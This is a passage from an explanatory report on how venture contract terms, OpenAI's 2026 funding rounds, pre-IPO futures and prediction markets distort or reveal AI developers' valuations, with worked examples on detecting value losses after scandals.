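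Anti-dilution clauses protect investors if the company later sells shares more cheaply. Suppose an investor bought 10 million preferred shares at $10, and the company, which has 100 million shares in total, then sells 20 million more at $5. Under a "full ratchet", the investor's shares convert as if they had also cost $5, so they become 20 million common shares. The milder weighted-average version takes account of how many cheap shares the company sold:

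new conversion price = $10 × (100 + 10) ÷ (100 + 20) = $9.17

The 10 in the numerator is the number of shares, in millions, that the new money would have bought at the old price. The investor ends up with about 10.9 million common shares. Either clause makes the original shares more valuable, which supports a higher price when the investor buys them. It also makes a later price cut expensive for founders and employees, who have no such protection, so they may prefer to keep the share price unchanged and offer the next investor a large preference.

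### Conditional money and computing deals

An investor can also agree to pay part of the money later, only if the company does well. Suppose a developer is equally likely to end up worth $150 billion or $30 billion, an average of $90 billion. An investor pays $2 billion now and promises to invest another $8 billion at the same share price if the developer turns out to be worth $150 billion. Ignoring dilution, the investor breaks even at a headline valuation of $130 billion, because the chance to buy shares cheaply later makes up for overpaying now.

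Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI's March 2026 round depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If Amazon can invest that $35 billion later at the March price, it holds an option like the one in the example. The $852 billion valuation also counts the whole $122 billion as if OpenAI had already received it. Without the conditional $35 billion, the valuation would be $817 billion.

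Amazon and Nvidia were OpenAI's suppliers as well as its investors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced their investments alongside a partnership with Amazon and an agreement with Nvidia to obtain computing capacity. A supplier can recover part of an inflated share price through its sales to the company. If a chipmaker pays $10 billion for 10% of a developer and expects $3.5 billion of extra profit from the developer's orders, it breaks even when the stake is worth $6.5 billion. The headline valuation is again $100 billion and the company's value $65 billion, this time without any liquidation preference.

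Paying for shares with computing services instead of cash has a similar effect. If the services have a list price of $10 billion but the developer could have bought them elsewhere for $7 billion, the investor has paid 30% less than the headline price. Outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, the supply deals added to OpenAI's valuation.

### How Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the overstatement

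Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 US companies that had reached a headline valuation above $1 billion. With the help of lawyers, they took the contract terms from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out the rights of each class of share.

Their model starts from the price that the newest investors paid and works back to the company's value. It first calculates what those investors would receive at every possible exit, meaning a sale, listing or closure. For ordinary preferred shares in a sale, with no other investors to pay, the rule is:

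payoff = the larger of (ownership share × exit value) and (amount invested, or the whole exit value if that is less)

The model then assigns probabilities to the exits by assuming that the company's value moves randomly with an annual volatility of 90%, that an exit comes after four years on average, and that more valuable companies are more likely to go public. It solves for the current company value at which the average payoff, discounted at 2.5% a year, equals the amount invested. The two-outcome example above is a simplified version of this calculation.

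Headline valuations averaged 48% above the model's fair values, with a median overstatement of 37%. The newest share price averaged 56% above the fair value of common shares. Of the 135 companies, 14 had headline valuations more than double their fair value, and 65 had fair values below $1 billion.

The next table shows how often the newest investors had each protection and how much it matters for an imaginary company that raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion. The last column, calculated from the model's fair values, shows the fall in value that an unchanged headline valuation would hide if the previous round had only standard terms.

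| Term given to the newest investors | Share of the 135 companies | Overstatement in the imaginary company | Fall hidden by a flat headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money back once in a sale, equal ranking | Standard | 30% | – |
| Ranking ahead of all other investors | 30% | 36% | 5% |
| Preference above the amount invested | 7% | 42% at 1.25 times, 94% at twice | 9% or 33% |
| Participation without a cap | 12%, including capped versions | 53% | 15% |
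| Guaranteed return at a listing | 15% | 56% for money back | 17% |
| Veto over listings below half the headline | 24% | 48% | 12% |

Every fall in the last column is larger than the 3% average for cyber incidents, so an unchanged headline price could hide a serious reputational loss. Changes in contract terms between two rounds may therefore be better evidence of investors' doubts than the change in price. If a developer's new investors demand a guaranteed return that earlier investors did not ask for, something has made investors less confident. An observer would still need to check whether investors were demanding the same guarantee from other developers.

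### Objections to the model

Assuming a lower volatility changes the result little. The median overstatement was 37% in the main estimate, which uses a volatility of 90% a year, and the two economists got 38% with a volatility of 70% and 35% with 50%. The 90% comes from studies of venture capital investments in general, and large, established companies are probably steadier. The daily volatility of 4% used for AI developers in earlier calculations equals about 63% a year.

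Gornall and Strebulaev's assumptions about investors' behaviour matter more. They assume that investors who can block a low-priced listing will do so. If investors never block one, the median overstatement drops to 27%. Preferred shareholders may also lose their rights in a later rescue financing, and assuming a 25% chance of this lowers the median to 28%. If the company always chooses between a sale and a listing to suit its common shareholders, the median is 23%, though Gornall and Strebulaev consider that unrealistic. They changed one assumption at a time, so several changes together could reduce the overstatement further.

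More fundamentally, the model assumes the newest investors paid a fair price for their contract. If a chipmaker overpaid for its stake to win orders from the company, the model would put the company's value too high. Side letters, private agreements with individual investors, can also add guarantees that don't appear in the certificate.

The companies' later history offers some support for the model. By February 2018, 51 of them had listed, been acquired or failed. The worst-performing fifth of these had an average overstatement of 113%, compared with 43% for the best-performing fifth. Part of this gap is automatic, because an inflated headline valuation makes any later sale look worse. But the gap also fits the idea that struggling companies offer investors generous terms to keep their valuations up.

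The average overstatement of 48% is a poor guess for OpenAI. The data end in February 2017, before today's AI funding rounds, and the highest headline valuation in the sample, Facebook's $114 billion from 2011, is less than a tenth of what OpenAI sought in 2026. Overstatement also tended to be smaller at the largest companies. It was 12% at Uber, and the combined headline valuation of all 135 companies is only 26% above their combined fair value.

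### OpenAI's round of autumn 2026

OpenAI began seeking new money in September 2026, and reports differ on the valuation it wanted. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* says early talks discussed $1.2 trillion or more. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, puts the original figure at $1.4 trillion. Talk Fuse's *OpenAI secures $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion.

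By 22 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reports that some investors had objected to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round.

OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November, and the expected total had fallen to $20 billion. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated CNBC's higher figure of $15 billion. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, summarises a Financial Times report of 1 December that again put the first instalment at about $11 billion. By then, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The $15 billion may have included money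 that investors had promised but not yet paid.

The autumn figure of $1.25 trillion excludes the new money, while the March figure of $852 billion includes it. Comparing the two gives the change in share price, because both cover the shares that existed between the rounds. If the number of shares hardly changed during that time, the price rose by about 47%. The autumn headline valuation, which adds up to $20 billion of new money, would be as much as $1.27 trillion.

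The price, approximate size and likely participants are public, but the protective terms are not. Journalists have not reported any guaranteed return, veto or enlarged preference, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since such terms rarely reach the press. Dina reports that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the Emirates alongside the investment. The capacity could be worth more to OpenAI than a higher share price, or the investors could be paying extra to win a customer.

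A company has to file a new certificate of incorporation when it creates a class of shares, so outsiders may eventually be able to read some of OpenAI's terms. The certificate may still omit important details. For instance, the payments company Stripe defined one share price in its certificate by referring to a private agreement.

Uber's case illustrates how much the missing terms could matter. Its newest investors had few special rights, and its valuation was 12% too high. A right to veto a low-priced listing would have raised that overstatement to 52%. If OpenAI's valuation was 12% too high in March and 52% too high in autumn, the true rise was 8% rather than 47%. With the same March figure, the company's value fell between the rounds only if the autumn overstatement was above 64%. Several companies in the 2017 sample exceeded that, but most of the largest were far below it.

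### The gap between the price asked and the price obtained

The $1.25 trillion OpenAI got is 11% less than it sought if it wanted $1.4 trillion, and 17% less if it wanted $1.5 trillion. It is 4% more than the $1.2 trillion asked for in the first reported talks. An opening price in a negotiation is much like an asking price on a secondary platform, because the seller can name any figure and expects to come down.

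The gap also has too many possible causes, of which safety news is at most one. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) attributes the reduced target to a sell-off in listed AI shares. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, describes investors frustrated by OpenAI's opaque finances and worried about its spending. OpenAI had also told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Any fall in value from that correction resembles the readjustment effect in accounting frauds, although such a large correction may also reduce trust in the company.

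Subtracting Anthropic's shortfall from OpenAI's doesn't help much, because OpenAI's is measured from a price it proposed and Anthropic's from what people expected. Faisal notes that Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion after early expectations of $2 trillion, a shortfall of 25%. OpenAI did well by that standard, although the same article describes it as struggling to find investors.

The amount raised is better evidence. OpenAI cut its price and still had only $11 billion of the $30 billion it first wanted. If a seller can't sell everything at a fixed price, potential buyers of the remainder value it at less than that price. A larger sale on the same terms would therefore probably have valued OpenAI below $1.25 trillion. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below that valuation unless sentiment towards AI improved.

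Investors who did pay the full price may also have wanted to protect the reported value of shares they already owned. One financial adviser said there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. Suppose OpenAI was really worth $1 trillion, and an investor who already owned 5% put in another $1 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new shares would be worth $0.8 billion, a loss of $0.2 billion, but the investor could keep reporting the old stake at $62.5 billion instead of $50 billion. Funds that copy round prices would also report the higher value.

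Even without these distortions, the two prices were too far apart in time to show the effect of one piece of news. OpenAI had set the price of the March round by 27 February, when it announced a valuation of $730 billion before new money. Investors who joined during the next month paid on the same basis. About 165 trading days passed between 27 February and the October price cut. At a daily volatility of 4%, the smallest detectable fall over that period is about 76%, calculated in logarithms.

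### Why down rounds are rare and late

A down round would be harder to explain away, but few companies have one. Agarwal and colleagues found only six in their study of fund marks. Of the 135 companies Gornall and Strebulaev examined, only two had lost their billion-dollar valuations in a down round by February 2018. By the model's estimates, 65 had never been worth a billion dollars.

A developer with a year's cash has little reason to negotiate a new share price in the month after a scandal. OpenAI's March round brought in up to $87 billion without conditions, and its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion. At that rate, the money would last more than six quarters. This estimate is rough because the loss includes shares given to staff, which use no cash, and excludes some spending on equipment.

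If a company delays its next funding round, growth can also hide the loss. Suppose a scandal permanently cuts a developer's value by 20%, and the value then grows by 3% a month. After a year it's 14% above the old level, so a round held then shows only an increase. Without the scandal, the value would have risen 43%, so shareholders still have a fifth less than they would have had.

A company that runs short of money can still avoid a down round, in which it sells shares at a lower price than in the previous round, by borrowing, cutting costs or offering new investors better terms. Founders and employees have good reason to prefer these alternatives, because a down round can trigger anti-dilution clauses that shrink their stakes and may leave staff with options to buy shares for more than the shares are worth.

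Some attempts to raise money fail without anyone outside noticing. A developer might approach five funds after a scandal, receive offers 30% below its last price and withdraw. Because it sold no shares, databases still show its last headline valuation. OpenAI's difficulties became public because the Financial Times found six people willing to discuss them. A smaller developer could probably keep a failed round quiet.

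Down rounds are therefore an unrepresentative sample of the companies that lost value. If ten developers each lost 30% of their value and only two ran short of cash within a year, the record would contain at most two down rounds. These would come from companies with weak finances, whose investors could demand a bigger discount than the scandal alone would justify.

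## Pre-IPO futures and prediction markets

Since late 2025, crypto exchanges have offered pre-IPO perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that track the expected share price or total value of a company that has not yet listed. Prediction markets offer contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as OpenAI reaching a valuation of $1 trillion by the end of June. A company's board can block a share sale or delay a funding round, but it has no control over trading in these contracts. Their prices can change at any hour, so they might show a reaction to safety news within minutes. Neither type of contract gives its holder a share or any right to one, so their prices are only weakly linked to the value of real shares.

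### Margin and funding payments

Suppose a contract on OpenAI trades at $1,300, with each dollar representing $1 billion of company value. A trader who expects a rise buys ten contracts, a position of $13,000. With fivefold leverage, she deposits $2,600 as margin instead of paying the full amount, and the exchange holds the margin to cover her losses. If the price rises 10%, she gains $1,300. If it falls by almost 20%, the exchange closes her position, because a 20% fall would use up her whole deposit. Another trader has sold the ten contracts and gains whatever she loses.

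Exchanges usually cap leverage on these contracts at three to five times, according to Howcroft's *Crypto exchanges cash in on SpaceX frenzy with pre-IPO derivatives*. CoinGape reports that Binance, one of the largest crypto exchanges, allowed up to 20 times on OpenAI. At that level, a 5% fall wipes out a buyer's margin. When prices drop sharply, exchanges close many losing positions at once by selling the contracts, which pushes the price even lower. The price in the first hour after bad news can therefore exaggerate the damage, so an observer should also check the price a day later.

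An ordinary future has a final day, on which the exchange settles it at the market price of the underlying asset. That keeps the two prices close as the day approaches. Perpetual futures rely on funding payments instead. Every hour or every eight hours, depending on the exchange, buyers pay sellers if the contract is above a reference price, and sellers pay buyers if it is below. Gupta and Polson (2026), in *Perpetual Futures for Stocks*, give a formula that for a single payment comes to:

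funding payment = position × (fixed rate + gap, up to a cap)

gap = (contract price − reference price) ÷ reference price

With a reference price of $1,250, the $1,300 contract is 4% above it. If the fixed rate is 0.01% and the cap is 0.5%, the buyer pays 0.51% of the $13,000 position, or about $66, at each payment. Some buyers will find that too expensive and sell, which brings the price back towards the reference. Beyond the cap, a wider gap doesn't raise the rate buyers pay, so the gap will narrow only if someone is willing to bet on a fall.

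### Where the reference price comes from

A contract on a listed share uses the share price as its reference, but for a private company each exchange has to construct a substitute. Ved's *Hyperliquid* compares two methods used on the crypto trading network of that name, where separate firms run their own contracts. Trade.xyz takes its reference entirely from its own order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, while Ventuals added outside data. DefiLlama's *Ventuals OpenAI Valuation Perp* says the reference for the OpenAI contract combines valuations from the pricing service Notice with a two-hour average of the contract's own price.

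The Trade.xyz method is circular. Block Scholes' *How On-Chain Markets Have Priced Recent IPOs* (2026) describes the reference as a lagged version of the contract price. If buyers push the contract up 10% and keep it there, the reference also rises 10%, the gap closes and the funding payments shrink. Funding can dampen a sudden jump, but it can't pull the price towards the company's true value.

Exchanges have also deliberately weakened the payments. On Hyperliquid, the multiplier that converts the gap into a payment is a hundred times smaller for pre-IPO contracts than for other contracts on real-world assets. During the first day of trading in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that listed in May 2026, the contract rose so far above its slow-moving reference that buyers were paying 0.0105% an hour. Block Scholes calculate that they would have paid more than 1% an hour with the normal multiplier.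 On Binance, buyers pay a flat 0.005% every eight hours, about 5.5% a year, whatever the gap, and the exchange OKX fixes its rate at zero. Fixed rates can't show whether buyers or sellers are more eager, although CoinMarketCap (2026) calls funding the only honest sign of this.

Even a high funding rate may not bring a contract's price back to its reference price. On 1 June 2026, buyers of the Ventuals contract on OpenAI were paying funding at a rate of 53% a year. On 13 June, DefiLlama (2026) still listed the contract at $1,354, 15% above its reference price of $1,170. If the contract's own price made up half of that reference price, Notice's valuation of OpenAI must have been about $986 billion, and the contract was trading 37% above it.

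Gupta and Polson don't regard such a premium as a mistake. Many people want to bet on OpenAI and can't buy its shares. Someone has to sell them the contracts, and a seller who can't borrow or buy real shares to offset the risk will want a higher price as compensation. In their model:

premium = variance of the listing value × excess demand ÷ sellers' tolerance for risk

This premium can change with the news, so it may not cancel out of the percentage change in price as a constant percentage premium would. Suppose the company is worth $100 and the contract trades at $115. A scandal cuts the value to $95 and raises annual volatility from 60% to 70%. The variance of the listing value, in dollars, rises by 23%, which raises the premium from $15 to $18.43. The contract then falls to $113.43, so a 5% loss in value appears as a 1.4% fall in price. If the scandal also deterred the buyers who were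 paying for access, excess demand would drop and the contract could fall by more than 5%.

Kraken's OpenAI contract has a different weakness, which is that its pricing could spread a real fall over a longer period. According to Kraken's *Trade Anthropic and Open AI at up to 5x leverage*, the exchange prices the contract from a smoothed, tightly bounded index so that a brief plunge in a thin market doesn't wipe out traders' margin.

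### What short selling adds

The main advantage of futures over brokers' quotes is that sceptics can push the price down, which they can rarely do with private shares. Anyone with an account and margin can sell a future. The seven investors in the earlier example who cut their valuations after a scandal could have sold contracts the same afternoon, and on Binance they would have received the funding payments while they waited.

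The amounts traders can stake are small, though. Ventuals capped all positions in its OpenAI contract at $5 million. Coinbase limited the contract to $200,000 at fivefold leverage, according to BabyPips (2026). An investment firm convinced that a trillion-dollar company had lost a tenth of its value could bet very little on that view. Howcroft adds that the contracts are generally closed to US investors, which excludes many of the people who know OpenAI best.

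Traders don't always sell futures because they are pessimistic about a company. Gupta and Polson point out that an employee who can't yet sell shares could sell futures to protect against a fall in the shares' value. If many employees did this in the months before a listing, they would put downward pressure on the futures price even without bad news.

### OpenAI's futures from May to November 2026

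Binance launched its OpenAI contract in late May at around $1,471 per share. OpenAI had not published a share count, so Binance assumed one billion shares, which implies a valuation of about $1.47 trillion. loris.tools' *OpenAI (OPENAI) Perpetual Futures Market Data* (2026) lists prices at 11 exchanges on 1 June, and Sharpe AI's *OPENAI Perp Funding* gives a median price from on or before 30 July. EconoTimes' *Binance Held 84% of Anthropic-Linked Perpetual Open Interest* (2026) reports open interest, the total value of contracts outstanding, for 2 November.

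| Date in 2026 | Price | Trading in 24 hours | Open interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | $1,468 (median of 11 exchanges) | $12.3 million | $13.3 million | loris.tools |
| 13 June | $1,354 (Ventuals only) | $0.4 million | $2.3 million | DefiLlama |
| By 30 July | $1,291 (median) | – | $24.8 million | Sharpe AI |
| 2 November | – | – | $27.8 million | EconoTimes |

Such a series needs consistent units. The loris.tools page gives an average price of $1,288 for 1 June, but that average includes $1.47 from an exchange that quotes the contract in thousands, and a probably stale price of exactly $1,000 from another. The median price fell 12% between 1 June and July, but comparing the $1,288 with July's $1,291 would suggest almost no change.

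Changes in share count can cause the same kind of error. Allium's *Pricing SpaceX Pre-IPO Onchain* notes that a SpaceX filing in early June raised the company's number of shares from 11.87 billion to 13.08 billion. If the company's total value stays the same, that change lowers the value of each share by 9%. Coinbase avoided the problem by basing its contracts on the value of the whole company.

The Ventuals series also ended abruptly when the firm shut down in June and settled its markets by the 18th, according to BanklessTimes' *Ventuals Winds Down After $650M in Pre-IPO Perps Volume* (2026). Anyone who had recorded its OpenAI price for months as a baseline would have had to start again with a contract that used a different reference.

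OpenAI's futures price of $1,291 implies a valuation 38% higher than the $933 billion at which Caplight valued the company in July. In theory, an investor could buy private shares at the lower price, sell futures at the higher one and collect the difference when OpenAI listed, and enough of these trades would close the gap. But the shares take weeks to change hands, OpenAI can block the sale, and the investor would have to post more margin immediately if the futures price rose. OpenAI also may not list. AAP's *Binance Expands Pre-IPO Perpetuals with OpenAI Listing Following Strong Early Market Response* explains that Binance may then delist the contract and settle it by a process of its own.

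Part of the difference may be reasonable, because the futures are priced on an eventual listing, while Caplight's figure is for private shares that are hard to sell. Some evidence also supports the futures prices. Denk and Shehdula's *Gain exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI before the IPO* compared futures on both companies with the terms of their next funding rounds and found that prices had anticipated terms that became public later, even though only about $100,000 of contracts traded each day. OpenAI's autumn round, at $1.25 trillion, was 3% below the July futures price but 15% below the price on 1 June, so the match depends on the month chosen.

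### Depth and the smallest detectable fall

Trading in pre-IPO contracts tends to pick up shortly before a company lists, when a public share price is about to make the contracts unnecessary. Anthropic contracts on Hyperliquid averaged $7 million a day in September 2026 and $75 million a day from 5 November, two weeks before the company's first trade. Daily trading in Cerebras contracts ranged from $0.6 million to $9.6 million before the listing and reached $281 million on listing day, according to Ved. SpaceX's pre-IPO market grew from $77,000 a day to $1.4 billion, Denk and Shehdula report. SpaceX accounted for 79% of early trading in pre-IPO contracts on Binance and OpenAI for 11%, according to ChainCatcher. Trading in OpenAI's futures will probably increase sharply in 2027 if the company lists then.

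The spread between the best bid and the best asking price also narrows. For Cerebras, it reached nearly 50% at launch, had a median of 1.04% on the first day and had fallen to 0.26% by the eve of the listing. A 5% fall in the price would have been easy to distinguish from the spread on any day after the launch.

A narrow spread makes the price precise but not necessarily accurate. On 1 June, OpenAI prices on eight of the 11 exchanges were within 2% of each other, but traders buy wherever the price is lower, which can bring prices together even when they are all wrong. Ventuals, the one exchange with outside data in its reference, was 6% below Binance. If both were equally inaccurate and their errors were independent, each had a typical error of about 5%. With that error, readings three days apart and a daily volatility of 4%, the smallest detectable fall would be about 28%, compared with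 19% for a listed share.

An observer could detect smaller falls by using a shorter interval. If a volatility of 4% a day is spread evenly over 24 hours and the reading error doesn't change within the hour, the smallest detectable fall over one hour is about 2.3%, which is less than the 3% loss from a typical cyber incident. Measuring over an hour requires knowing the minute the news came out and assumes that traders judge its importance within the hour. In June, only about $0.5 million of OpenAI contracts changed hands in an average hour, so a single large sale could cause a similar fall.

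Over longer intervals, other news confounds the measurement, as it does for shares. EconoTimes' *Binance Anthropic Perpetual Drops 8.8% Over Two Sessions* (2026) describes a fall in mid-October that coincided with higher US inflation and concern about the cost of financing AI infrastructure. At a daily volatility of 4%, a two-day fall of 8.8% is about 1.6 standard deviations, so it needs no special explanation.

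### Tokens linked to private shares

Crypto platforms also sell tokens meant to follow a private company's share price. PreStocks sells tokens that it describes as backed by special purpose vehicles with direct or indirect investments in the company. The Information reports that the exchange Bitget instead structured its SpaceX token as a debt that mirrors the company's performance. Bitget sold the first batch at $650 per token, and the price later reached $903.

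The difference matters when a company rejects the share transfers behind a token, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. CoinGecko's *OpenAI PreStocks* records a 16% drop in the OpenAI token after one such warning. The warning made buyers doubt whether the token had any shares behind it, but it gave OpenAI's customers no reason to trust the company less. Futures and prediction markets don't depend on share transfers, so a fall in the token while the futures hold steady suggests a legal problem with the token.

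The OpenAI PreStocks tokens were worth about $2.6 million in total, and $131,527 worth traded in a day. A market this small adds little to the information already available from futures prices.

### How a prediction market prices a valuation

If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 42 cents, traders see roughly a 42% chance of the event. Before SpaceX listed, Polymarket offered contracts on whether its market value would exceed certain levels at the end of its first trading day. The Information reports that the contract for $1.2 trillion had attracted $3 million in trading and stood at 98 cents. Polymarket also offered contracts on whether OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a $1 trillion valuation by the end of June. Their prices implied a 20% chance for OpenAI and a 93% chance for Anthropic.

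At about the same time, OpenAI's futures implied a value of nearly $1.5 trillion. The two markets appear to disagree because their prices depended on different numbers. Polymarket settled its contracts using data on private share trades from Nasdaq Private Market, which organises such trades, so traders had to predict what that data would be on 30 June. If a scandal broke in mid-June and private sales take six weeks to complete, a trader might reasonably expect no effect on the data before the deadline, and the contract price need not move. Even though the contracts trade continuously, their prices can therefore be as slow to reflect events as secondary market data.

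To convert a company's value into a contract price, an observer needs a model of how the value might change. The usual choice is lognormal, which means that percentage changes in value follow a bell curve when measured in logarithms. If traders expect no average growth and interest is ignored:

contract price = N( (ln(V ÷ K) − σ²T ÷ 2) ÷ (σ√T) )

V is the company's value today, K the threshold, σ the annual volatility and T the number of years left. N uses the standard bell curve to convert the result into a probability.

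Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company is worth more in six months than it is today, and the volatility of the company's value is 60%. V equals K, so the logarithm is zero. σ²T ÷ 2 is 0.09 and σ√T is 0.424, which gives a price of N(−0.212), or 42 cents. The price is below 50 cents because the company's value can more than double but can't fall by more than 100%, so a few very large gains balance a larger number of losses. The most likely outcome is a slight fall. If bad news then cuts the value by 5%, the logarithm becomes −0.051 and the price drops to N(−0.333), or 37 cents.

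| Fall in the company's value | Contract that pays above today's value | Contract that pays above twice today's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 3% | 39 cents | 2.8 cents |
| 5% | 37 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 10% | 32 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 20% | 23 cents | 0.9 cents |

Near today's value, a one-cent change in the contract's price corresponds to a change of about 1.1% in the company's value. If the bid were 40 cents and the asking price 44, the spread would be almost as large as the effect of a 5% fall. If the last trade before the news was at the asking price and the first one after was at the bid, the recorded price would drop by 4 cents even if nobody had changed their mind about the company's value. A 5% fall would move the contract with the distant threshold by less than a cent, so that contract is useless for this purpose.

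Some real contracts barely trade. Orrery's *OpenAI IPO closing market cap above $1.4T?* shows one at 39 cents, with no trades in 24 hours, no price change in seven days and $1,500 of liquidity. It had about 20 months to run, so the formula implies that ordinary movements in OpenAI's value should have changed the price by around 4 cents in a week. The unchanged price shows only that nobody was trading. Researchers face a similar problem when they use the midpoint between the best bid and best asking price on Kalshi, a US prediction market. If the bid is 20 cents and the asking price is 60, the midpoint is 40, but there may be nobody willing to trade at that price.

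The formula also has two unknowns, value and volatility, and one contract price isn't enough to separate them. Bad news could easily lower the company's value and raise traders' estimate of its volatility. A rise in that estimate from 60% to 80% would by itself lower the 42-cent contract to 39 cents, as would a 3% loss of value.

Contracts with different thresholds can be used to estimate how likely traders think each range of values is. Polymarket had 16 for SpaceX, from $1 trillion to $4 trillion. If the contract for $1.4 trillion costs 40 cents and the one for $1.6 trillion costs 25, traders see a 15% chance of a value in between. The probabilities for all the intervals give an average value and a range of uncertainty. This works only if every contract has a recent price.

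The Polymarket contracts on OpenAI need a different formula because they pay if the valuation reaches $1 trillion at any time before the deadline, which is roughly twice as likely as the valuation being above $1 trillion at the deadline. With five weeks left, a price of 20 cents implies a current valuation of about $800 billion if volatility is 60%, or $860 billion if it is 40%. That 7% difference is more than twice the average loss after a cyber incident.

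US law limits who can trade on valuations. A lawyer told The Information that contracts directly referring to securities fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that only national securities exchanges can offer them to ordinary investors. Polymarket therefore offered its valuation contracts to customers outside the US, while Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI and SpaceX covered questions such as which month each company would announce a listing.

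### Listing dates and departures

A contract on a listing date measures whether and when a company is expected to list. When OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing for the sake of safety work, any contract that paid out on such a listing should have become almost worthless, even though the decision might have improved the company's reputation for caution.

Listing dates can also affect contracts that look like bets on value. Accrue's *OpenAI IPO Closing Market Cap* describes a set of contracts on the company's value at the end of its first trading day, with a separate outcome if it doesn't list by 31 December 2026. The price of a valuation contract in such a set is:

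contract price = chance of a listing × chance of exceeding the threshold if it lists

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company lists its shares by a deadline and its valuation exceeds a threshold. If the chance of listing is 60% and the chance of exceeding the threshold after listing is 50%, the contract's price is 30 cents. If the company postpones its listing and the first chance drops to 5% while the second stays at 50%, the price drops to 2.5 cents. An observer who overlooked the listing condition and applied the lognormal formula, with six months left and 60% volatility, would conclude that the company had lost 46% of its value.

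Contracts on executive departures are equally hard to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Sam Altman stops being OpenAI's chief executive by the end of the year, and a scandal raises its price from 10 to 20 cents. The extra ten percentage points of probability imply a 2% loss in OpenAI's value if his departure would reduce it by 20%, but a gain if investors would welcome a successor. The price doesn't show which is true, and it doesn't measure business lost while he remains in the job.

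A prediction market contract's payout can depend more on its wording than on the event. Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 lasted four days. A contract that paid on any dismissal would have paid in full, while one that required him to be out of the job at the end of the month would have paid nothing, even though the effect on OpenAI's value was the same.

### Moving a price on purpose

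Laboratory evidence on manipulation is fairly reassuring. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) had people trade an asset whose true value no single trader knew, but which the traders could work out by combining their information. In some sessions, the researchers promised some traders extra money if the price was high. These traders bid higher, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market price was no less accurate than in sessions without manipulators.

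Conditions in the laboratory favoured the honest traders. The manipulators all wanted a higher price, so the other traders, who were present and paying attention, could easily allow for the bias. The sessions were also too short to show whether a distortion can last for weeks in a market that few people watch.

In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, to push prices in a randomly chosen direction. They then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more volume, or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

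Traders with real money at stake have more reason to correct a wrong price, so the effects of manipulation might fade faster on Polymarket or Kalshi. But a contract on OpenAI's valuation that goes a day without a trade has few traders, little volume and no public share price to check it against. Rasooly and Rozzi found manipulation easiest under these conditions. A distortion lasting 60 days would span the entire period in which an observer looks for a scandal's effect.

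Such a contract is also cheap to manipulate. With $1,500 of liquidity, a few thousand dollars would probably move the price by many cents. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares, a 1% higher share price is worth about $200 million to its existing shareholders. Professional investors are unlikely to value the company using a contract with so little liquidity, but a journalist might quote its price as evidence that a scandal did no harm.

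Futures whose reference price is calculated partly from their own trading price can be manipulated in another way. A trader who keeps the Ventuals contract 10% higher for several hours raises its two-hour average by nearly 10%. That average is part of the reference that is supposed to correct the contract's price, so the reference rises too. If the contract tracked a listed share, the reference would not move and the trader would face growing funding payments.

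High trading volume can be misleading because some traders trade with themselves. In the Columbia University study *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket's public transaction records for groups of accounts that repeatedly opened and closed positions mainly with one another. They estimated that this wash trading made up about a quarter of all volume over roughly three years. The share reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in October.

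Most of these wash traders probably wanted to look active, perhaps to earn free tokens, rather than to change a price. The estimate also relies on trading patterns, since nobody has a confirmed list of wash traders to check it against. Wash trading matters to an observer mainly because it makes volume a poor guide to how many people's views a price reflects. At the average rate of 25%, a contract with $3 million in trading might have only $2.25 million of genuine trades, and far less in a month with heavy wash trading.

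### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees often know about a safety failure before the public does. If they sell futures or buy departure contracts, they make prices more accurate but the event's effect harder to measure. Suppose insiders push a contract down 3% in the week before a story appears, and it falls another 2% on the day. Comparing only the day before with the day after would miss more than half of the loss. Starting the measurement a week earlier would include the effect of the insiders' trades, but also a week of unrelated price movement.

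WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether such trading has taken place. Binance and Coinbase declined to tell Howcroft how many people had traded their SpaceX futures, and the data company Talos said the number couldn't be determined from public data. A sudden fall in the price of an OpenAI contract could come from an employee who has read an alarming test result, a fund hedging its shares, or a speculator who has run out of margin.

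## What the SpaceX and Anthropic listings revealed about the proxies

SpaceX's listing on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic's on 19 November produced public prices for two companies that investors had been valuing by proxy for months. Some futures prices were within 1% of prices on the exchange. The match is impressive but was partly luck, and it is weak evidence of how the same contracts would respond to a scandal.

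### One company, two share counts

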